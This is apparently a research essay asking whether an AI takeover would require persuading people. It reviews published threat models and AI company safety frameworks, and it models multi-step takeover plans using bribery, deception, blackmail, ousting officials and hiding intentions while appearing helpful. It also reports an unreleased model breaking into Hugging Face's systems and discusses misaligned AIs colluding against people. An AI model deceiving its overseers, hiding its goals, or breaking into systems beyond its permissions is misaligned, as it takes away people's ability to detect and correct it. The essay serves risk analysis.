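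AI takeover, as defined here, also doesn't require extinction, so Vermeer's first and last requirements don't apply to it directly. An AI seeking power wouldn't need the goal of killing everyone. If Cotra is right that AI systems could hold power while still depending on human workers, it wouldn't need to manage without people right away either. The other two requirements concern controlling physical systems and getting help in secret.

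Other researchers take persuasion seriously without making it a condition for every takeover. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* presents persuasion and manipulation as one of many possible ways an AI could take over. The AI it describes succeeds through communication, long-term planning and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

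### Karnofsky's doubts about mass persuasion

Most of these writers never explain why an AI could manage without persuading people. Karnofsky comes closest in an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, where he calls the persuasion of strangers an overrated risk. He expects that a million extra scientists would greatly speed up a scientific field, but that a million extra persuasion experts would achieve very little. Political campaigns spend huge sums trying to change votes, but researchers rarely find large effects. The best advice researchers have found is to emphasise issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. He thinks some AI studies find large effects because they ask about things people haven't thought about and don't act on.

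The later experiments with elite debaters support part of this, since the debaters' skill gave them only a limited advantage over ordinary people. But Karnofsky also said that the effects on behaviour were tiny, and the petition experiments showed that this claim was too broad, at least for easy acts.

Election campaigns are also an unusually hard test of persuasion, because each side answers the other's arguments and most voters have heard both sides many times. An AI arguing about a new subject might face no organised opposition at first, although it would probably attract some if it began to persuade people.

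Karnofsky thinks research and development matters much more than persuasion in an AI takeover. People rule over other animals because they invent things, and better technology has let small forces defeat larger ones defending their own territory. He expects AI systems to start a conflict with fewer resources than humanity, so they would need a technological advantage. This argument leaves open who would build the laboratories and factories while robots still couldn't.

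In the same interview, Karnofsky describes how an AI might wait, staying helpful, harmless and honest until it was writing everyone's code and people trusted it with everything. Such an AI would rely on being useful and hiding its intentions, without campaigning to change people's views. Karnofsky doubts that an AI could change strangers' minds, but he worries that people who form close relationships with AI companions might become their allies.

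### What AI companies track

AI companies also assess these risks, mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and AI autonomy, and rated each from low to critical. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion and low risk for the other three.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the list is for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion probably has the most trouble meeting the last condition, since public opinion usually changes slowly and can change back. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political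 campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that society could not cope with an AI able to make people act against their own interests. OpenAI's old scale ranked that ability one level above roughly being able to change a whole country. He argued that a company should track such a risk long before it becomes a problem, because waiting until then may be too late.

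OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still covers ways an AI might trick people. Its list of abilities for further research includes acting alone over long periods, which involves successful social engineering when a plan requires it, and undermining safeguards, for instance through deception. If a model combined long-range autonomy with a high level of skill in a tracked area such as cyberattacks, OpenAI would require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. These categories are closer to most takeover scenarios than the old persuasion category was, because they concern an AI with a plan of its own.

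OpenAI returned to persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that its older framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new one lists "harmful manipulation" among four major risks, a category that covers influence operations, election interference and other organised attempts to distort what people do. OpenAI sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand.

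The legal framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, whereas the older framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A manipulation campaign that started a riot might therefore meet the legal threshold while causing far less harm than the older framework requires.

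Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was rewriting the older framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated another model, Astra, a critical cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A misaligned AI with this skill could steal money and passwords that it would otherwise have to get from people, so it would have less need to bribe, deceive or persuade anyone.

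Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations. Akbulut and colleagues measured abilities of this kind in experiments with a chatbot that had a covert goal. The framework deals separately with models that might resist human control.

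Both companies therefore treat manipulation mainly as something people might do with AI. Limits on political campaigning and checks on suspicious customers make sense against that kind of misuse. They would do much less to stop a misaligned model inside the company, which would need help from staff and would have no customer account to close. So OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion is weak evidence about whether an AI would need persuasion to take over.

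### How the texts compare

The table uses the narrow definition of persuasion. "Optional" means the plan could still work if the AI paid, deceived or threatened people instead, or if people depended on it. The last column shows whether writers argue for their claims about human help or assume them.

| Text | Routes to human help | Persuasion | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI Ruin* | Payment, concealment, talking someone into a task | Optional | Assumed |
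| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Payment, deception, dependence | Optional | Partly argued, from real cases |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Manipulation, deception, threats, promises | Optional | Assumed, with examples |
| Carlsmith | Payment, promises, persuasion (including deception), coercion | Optional | Assumed, with examples |
| Cotra (2022) | Deception, dependence | Absent | Deception argued in detail |
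| *AI 2027* | Deception, dependence, payments to the public, political influence | Optional | Assumed, within a story |
| RAND, in Scientific American | Persuasion, concealment | Required for extinction, if "persuade" has its narrow meaning | Presented as a finding |
| TakeoverBench | Persuasion, social engineering | Central to this scenario, optional for takeover in general | Assumed |
| Karnofsky, in 80,000 Hours | Dependence, concealment, attachment to AI companions | Optional | Argued |
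| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Social engineering, deception | Absent from the tracked risks | Criteria given for what to track |
| OpenAI, 2026 legal framework | Deception, manipulation by people using AI | Optional | Assumed; approach to manipulation still exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Manipulation by people using AI | Tracked as misuse, not as a condition for takeover | Assumed |

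## Is changing minds really unnecessary? The argument step by step

Most published accounts of AI takeover take it for granted that an AI could get people's help without changing their convictions. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes a way to examine assumptions like this one. How likely a takeover is depends on facts about future technology that philosophers are poorly placed to judge, but they can ask what would have to be true for a gain in power by AI systems to leave people without any. We can ask the same about persuasion. An AI could take over without persuading anyone if four things were true:

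1. A takeover requires only a limited set of acts by people.
2. An AI can get each of these acts through payment, dependence or deception.
3. Together, those routes are reliable enough for the whole plan to work.
4. Opposition stays weak until it is too late to stop the AI.

Like the earlier comparison of routes, the list leaves out threats.

### How many people would a takeover need?

*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* repeats an older version of Yudkowsky's laboratory story that requires only one human act. The AI has to find at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into helping. Unlike the version in *AGI Ruin*, this one doesn't mention persuasion.

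Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to expect a much longer list. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he has access to knowledge other people have accumulated, and to banks and messaging systems that let people work together. How much of this he can use depends on whether others employ him, listen to him or elect him president. An AI would also depend on what people allow it, which might be very little. They might not let it own anything, and its earnings would probably go to its owners. Grace argues that cleverness alone doesn't make up for such limits, since the Manhattan Project still took years even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

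If Grace is right, an AI would need the continuing cooperation of a large part of society. But most of that cooperation is routine. A bank clerk who processes a transfer and a supplier who fills an order don't ask whether the customer deserves power, so even a million acts of cooperation could be easy to get if nearly all of them were ordinary business. The hard ones to get would be those that struck somebody as odd. Grace also thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, which would offset some of their disadvantages.

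Automation reduces the number of people an AI would need. In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how many it would still need once it supplied the expertise and people supplied only physical labor. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain an AI population with only thousands of people doing odd jobs around them. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because somebody has to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings. He adds that if a thousand people were ever enough, the AI could replace them with robots that broke down every week and keep repairing the robots.

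*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what an AI would lose by ending cooperation with people. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise, it keeps a fraction θ of its productivity. θ = 0 means the AI depends on people completely, and θ = 1 means it doesn't need them.

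Suppose that AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of them to live as well as they did before AI, and that a tenth is also enough to keep their labour going. If the AI cares nothing for people, trade can leave both sides better off only while θ is below 0.9, meaning that the AI would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, so a brilliant AI that still needed electricians would have a reason to keep paying them. Once θ reaches 1, people can keep their old standard of living only if they are able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce, or if it has come to care about them.

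Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable, and that people will become relatively less able to damage it. Neither assumption follows from the model, and people would keep their bargaining power if new jobs for them kept appearing. But the model helps to explain which kinds of help an AI would need for longest. An AI could stop paying technicians once robots could do their work, but it would still need people not to bomb its power stations for as long as they were able to.

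People also have to build the robots, so automation mostly moves the need for human help earlier. Companies are already building them for commercial reasons, so no AI has to convince them to.

### Acts that only a few officials can perform

Only a few officers can order an army to stay in its barracks, and only certain ministers can order a data centre to close. Each of them might refuse a bribe, check a forged message with a colleague, and not particularly need the AI.

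*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote that March, up from 36 percent in 1970, but this growing support did not stop the armed forces from turning against him. A few commanders mattered more than millions of voters, so an AI with the right officers on its side might not need public support. But the comparison also counts against the idea that persuasion is unnecessary, since many of those officers believed, without being paid to, that they were saving Chile from communism.

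The coup also shows one way to get around an official who won't cooperate. General Carlos Prats, the head of the army, opposed military intervention in politics. He resigned in August 1973 after losing the support of his fellow generals, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet, whom he believed loyal. Pinochet joined the coup less than three weeks later. An AI that could neither bribe nor fool a commander might similarly help force that person out, perhaps by leaking a scandal, and then try to bribe or fool the successor.

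David Hume raised a more general difficulty in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that every government rests on opinion because the governed always outnumber their governors. A sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion. An AI that ruled through human soldiers and police would have to lead them the same way.

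But Hume himself distinguished the opinion that a ruler has a right to power from the opinion that a government is in one's interest. Only the first is a conviction in the relevant sense. Guards who merely expect to do better under this ruler than under any likely replacement will still guard the palace, and an AI could create that expectation by paying them well or running the hospitals their families use. Such guards are less dependable when a rival offers more, but an AI with enough armed drones would not need guards.

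Some acts seem to require people to believe in them, such as keeping in force for decades a constitutional right for AI systems to govern. An AI could choose a plan that doesn't include such an act, so the second condition is plausible for some plans and false for others. But an AI that ruled out persuasion would have fewer plans to choose from.

### Helpers who change sides

Krook compares an AI that hires people for a crime to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only character who knows the whole plan. Krook notes that in almost every such film the original plan fails, and the mastermind has to come up with another while getting the team to safety. The films are poor evidence of how often real plans fail, because screenwriters need something to go wrong. But as in the films, team members who know only their own parts of a plan can't easily fix a problem that arises between those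 parts.

The same helpers may turn against the plan when they learn what it is. An AI that relied on many of them could lose them all at once, because a single news report might reach them all. Some would stop work, and others would tell investigators what they had done and where.

In the AI's favour, much of the help would already have served its purpose, and not everyone would leave or talk. Helpers who have taken bribes may keep quiet for fear of prison. Those in a town where the AI's company is the only large employer may decide they can't afford to leave their jobs.

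An AI might therefore be able to get deliveries made and documents signed by paying or deceiving people, but still want the operators in its power station's control room to believe in its cause.

### A plan with ten steps

A simple calculation shows how a route can be unnecessary and still matter a great deal. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often any of these routes would work in a real takeover attempt.

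Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. At each step the AI can try both payment and deception, each of which works half the time, independently of the other. The step fails only if both fail, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the AI can also try persuasion, which works only 20 percent of the time, again independently, the chance of failure falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the step succeeds 80 percent of the time.

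The whole plan has about a 5.6 percent chance of success (0.75¹⁰) without persuasion and about a 10.7 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) with it. Persuasion nearly doubles the chance of a takeover, even though no step requires it and it is the weakest of the three routes. It raises the chance of success at each step from 75 to 80 percent, a relative gain of about 7 percent, which compounds over ten steps to about 91 percent.

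The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table keeps the same success rates for the three routes, except where a row says otherwise.

| Assumption | Plan succeeds without persuasion | Plan succeeds with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| All steps and routes are independent | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| One of the ten steps can be won only by persuasion | 0% | 2.7% |
| At each step, payment and deception succeed or fail together | 0.1% | 0.6% |
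| All ten steps succeed or fail together | 75% | 80% |
| The AI can try three people at each step | 85% | 92% |

If one step can succeed only through persuasion, the plan is impossible without it. Even with persuasion, that step has a 20 percent chance of success. With the other nine steps at 80 percent each, the whole plan has about a 2.7 percent chance (0.8⁹ × 0.2), so a sensible AI would look for another.

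Payment and deception might fail on the same people, because some people are careful. An official who reports bribes would probably also phone to check a strange message. In that case, having both routes is no better than having one. Each step succeeds half the time, and adding persuasion multiplies the plan's chance of success by about six. But a careful official may also be hard to persuade. If persuasion works only on people whom money or lies would have won over anyway, it adds nothing, and the plan's chance of success stays at 0.1 percent.

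If the whole plan depends on whether anybody is monitoring the AI's accounts, all ten steps might succeed or fail together. The plan's chance of success is then the same as for a single step, and persuasion raises it only from 75 to 80 percent. The last row describes steps that almost anyone could perform, where the AI can ask someone else after a refusal. Persuasion adds little there, though the row leaves out the chance that someone who refused calls the police.

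Asking people to support AI rule could lead somebody to expose the plan. Suppose the AI tries persuasion at every step from the outset, and a fraction e of attempts expose the plan. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − e), which is below the 75 percent chance without persuasion whenever e is more than 6.25 percent, or one in 16. Above that rate, the AI would do better never to raise the subject. It could try persuasion only after the other routes had failed, but somebody who has just turned down a bribe and seen through a lie is unlikely to be receptive, so the 20 percent figure would be too high.

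Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against putting every path to disaster into one multiplication, and argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Blocking an essential step makes that path less likely, but we learn little about the total risk until we look at the alternatives and at weaknesses that several paths share. In the example, an AI with five independent ten-step plans would have about a 25 percent chance that at least one succeeded without persuasion, and about 43 percent with it. In practice the plans would hardly be independent, because people who discovered one would start looking for the others.

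### Who would raise the alarm?

The argument so far depends on nobody organising against the AI in time. Other AI systems might be the first to notice what it was doing. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My response to AI 2027* (2025) three months after the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors appeared. He accepted most of their story for the sake of argument but doubted that the AI could wipe people out so easily. Kokotajlo (2025) quotes his main reason in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, which is that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors and air filters by then. Buterin also wanted people to have AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them.

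Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival of similar strength could block any particular attack. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and thought a rival six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of their systems would have to be trustworthy, and he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that a six-month lag mattered little when factories and other physical equipment take years to put in place. He took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into a single project.

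Rivals could also share the same fault. Abram Demski pointed out in the discussion that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Lukas Finnveden thought that if every system were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. The commenter GideonF disagreed, arguing that if people offered one of three misaligned systems 80 percent of future resources, it might help them defeat the other two instead of settling for a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could not enforce such a bargain or check that the AI meant to keep it.

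The other AI systems would have the same trouble trusting one another, though, since each would know that its partners were willing to lie and break the law to get power. A single member of the conspiracy could also expose the rest by informing on them with good evidence, such as a record of an attempted escape.

People inside the company might also become suspicious. Davidson suggested that they ask both the AI and human experts for the fifty most promising ways to protect humanity, then check whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted this would settle the matter. The AI could fund many protective projects for show and neglect only those that would stop it, and staff would disagree about whether the gaps were sinister. He compared this to how people see OpenAI. Most don't want the company to gain unaccountable power, but when it does little to limit its own power, they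 disagree about whether this proves bad intentions.

Finnveden replied that if a company's whole staff distrusted its AI, the situation would be more like the US government and most of civil society jointly pressuring OpenAI, which he thought would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepted that, explaining that he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried employees below them.

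The AI has to make leaders doubt a warning, which means giving them a false belief about the facts. It doesn't have to convince anyone that it ought to rule. But a rival system or a worried engineer will be arguing the opposite, so the AI would have to argue more persuasively than they do as well as lie. That takes much the same skill that researchers measure when they test how far a chatbot can change people's opinions. A high score on such a test is therefore a warning sign, even if the AI would never use the skill to change anyone's values.

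### The political fight after discovery

Carlsmith thinks people might well win if the warnings succeed and the public learns that an AI is seeking power. He expects that they could contain some serious failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that each would prompt product recalls, new laws and international agreements. A frightening enough incident might lead to bans that once seemed out of the question. People have held back from powerful technologies before. Accidents led countries like the United States to build far fewer nuclear power stations, and most societies have rejected human cloning on ethical grounds. Carlsmith also says that in 1950 he would have expected many more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did.

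If an AI that relied on money and secrecy were discovered, then to stay switched on it would need people to defend it in public, and they would have to give reasons. This is the best argument that persuasion is necessary.

But people can defend an AI without thinking that it should rule. Its customers may fear losing their businesses, a government may fear falling behind a rival, and others may believe that the evidence is weak. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines an AI headquarters that is plainly gathering resources and doing some unethical things, while the full scale of the threat stays unclear. By the time it became clear, the headquarters might be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

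People might also decide that removing the AI would do too much damage. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with so many hidden copies that people could destroy them all only by shutting down the internet. They might then agree to share power with it, though he doubts this arrangement would last, since the AI would still have reasons to seek more power.

Supporters who believed that the AI deserved power would probably stay longest. The AI could probably manage without them in a fight that lasted a few days, but if the fight went on for years, through elections and court cases, even a small group of them could matter a lot, because they would keep campaigning after everyone else had lost interest.

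The condition about opposition is therefore the hardest of the four to defend. It is most believable if the AI gains a decisive advantage before anyone understands what it is doing, or if people already depend on it too heavily to be willing to switch it off when they find out. It is least believable in a slow takeover that people discover halfway through.

### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

People who call persuasion unnecessary may mean that a takeover does not logically require it. That claim holds despite every objection above, because it requires only one possible path on which people help for money, out of dependence or by mistake, and there seem to be several. The AI could even win the political fight after discovery without anyone coming to believe that it had a right to rule. But the claim is weak, because it would be true even if every such path were very unlikely.

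They may instead mean that persuasion is not the most likely route. This is plausible but unproven. Asking people for support reveals more than placing an order does, and persuasion works slowly on people with firm views. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that an AI would find much quicker ways to power than working through human politicians. But researchers have no more direct evidence about bribing or deceiving people into a takeover than about persuading them into one. Money and concealment may also matter most early on, with persuasion becoming more important once the plan is public.

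The third possible meaning, that persuasion is not worth measuring, doesn't follow from either of the others. In the ten-step example with independent routes, persuasion makes the difference in only one successful step out of 16 and is far from the most likely way to win any given step. Yet about 48 percent of the plans that succeed would have failed without it. Someone who dropped persuasion from the estimate because no step required it would understate the risk by almost half.

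The example also suggests that researchers should measure whether persuasion works on people whom money and lies don't sway, because its value to an AI depends mostly on that. The average shift in opinion among paid volunteers doesn't show this. An experiment could offer people a small payment for a harmless but improper favour, try a cover story on those who refuse, and then count how many of those who still refuse an AI could persuade. A second experiment could tell the helpers the truth and compare how many of those who were paid, deceived or persuaded keep helping.
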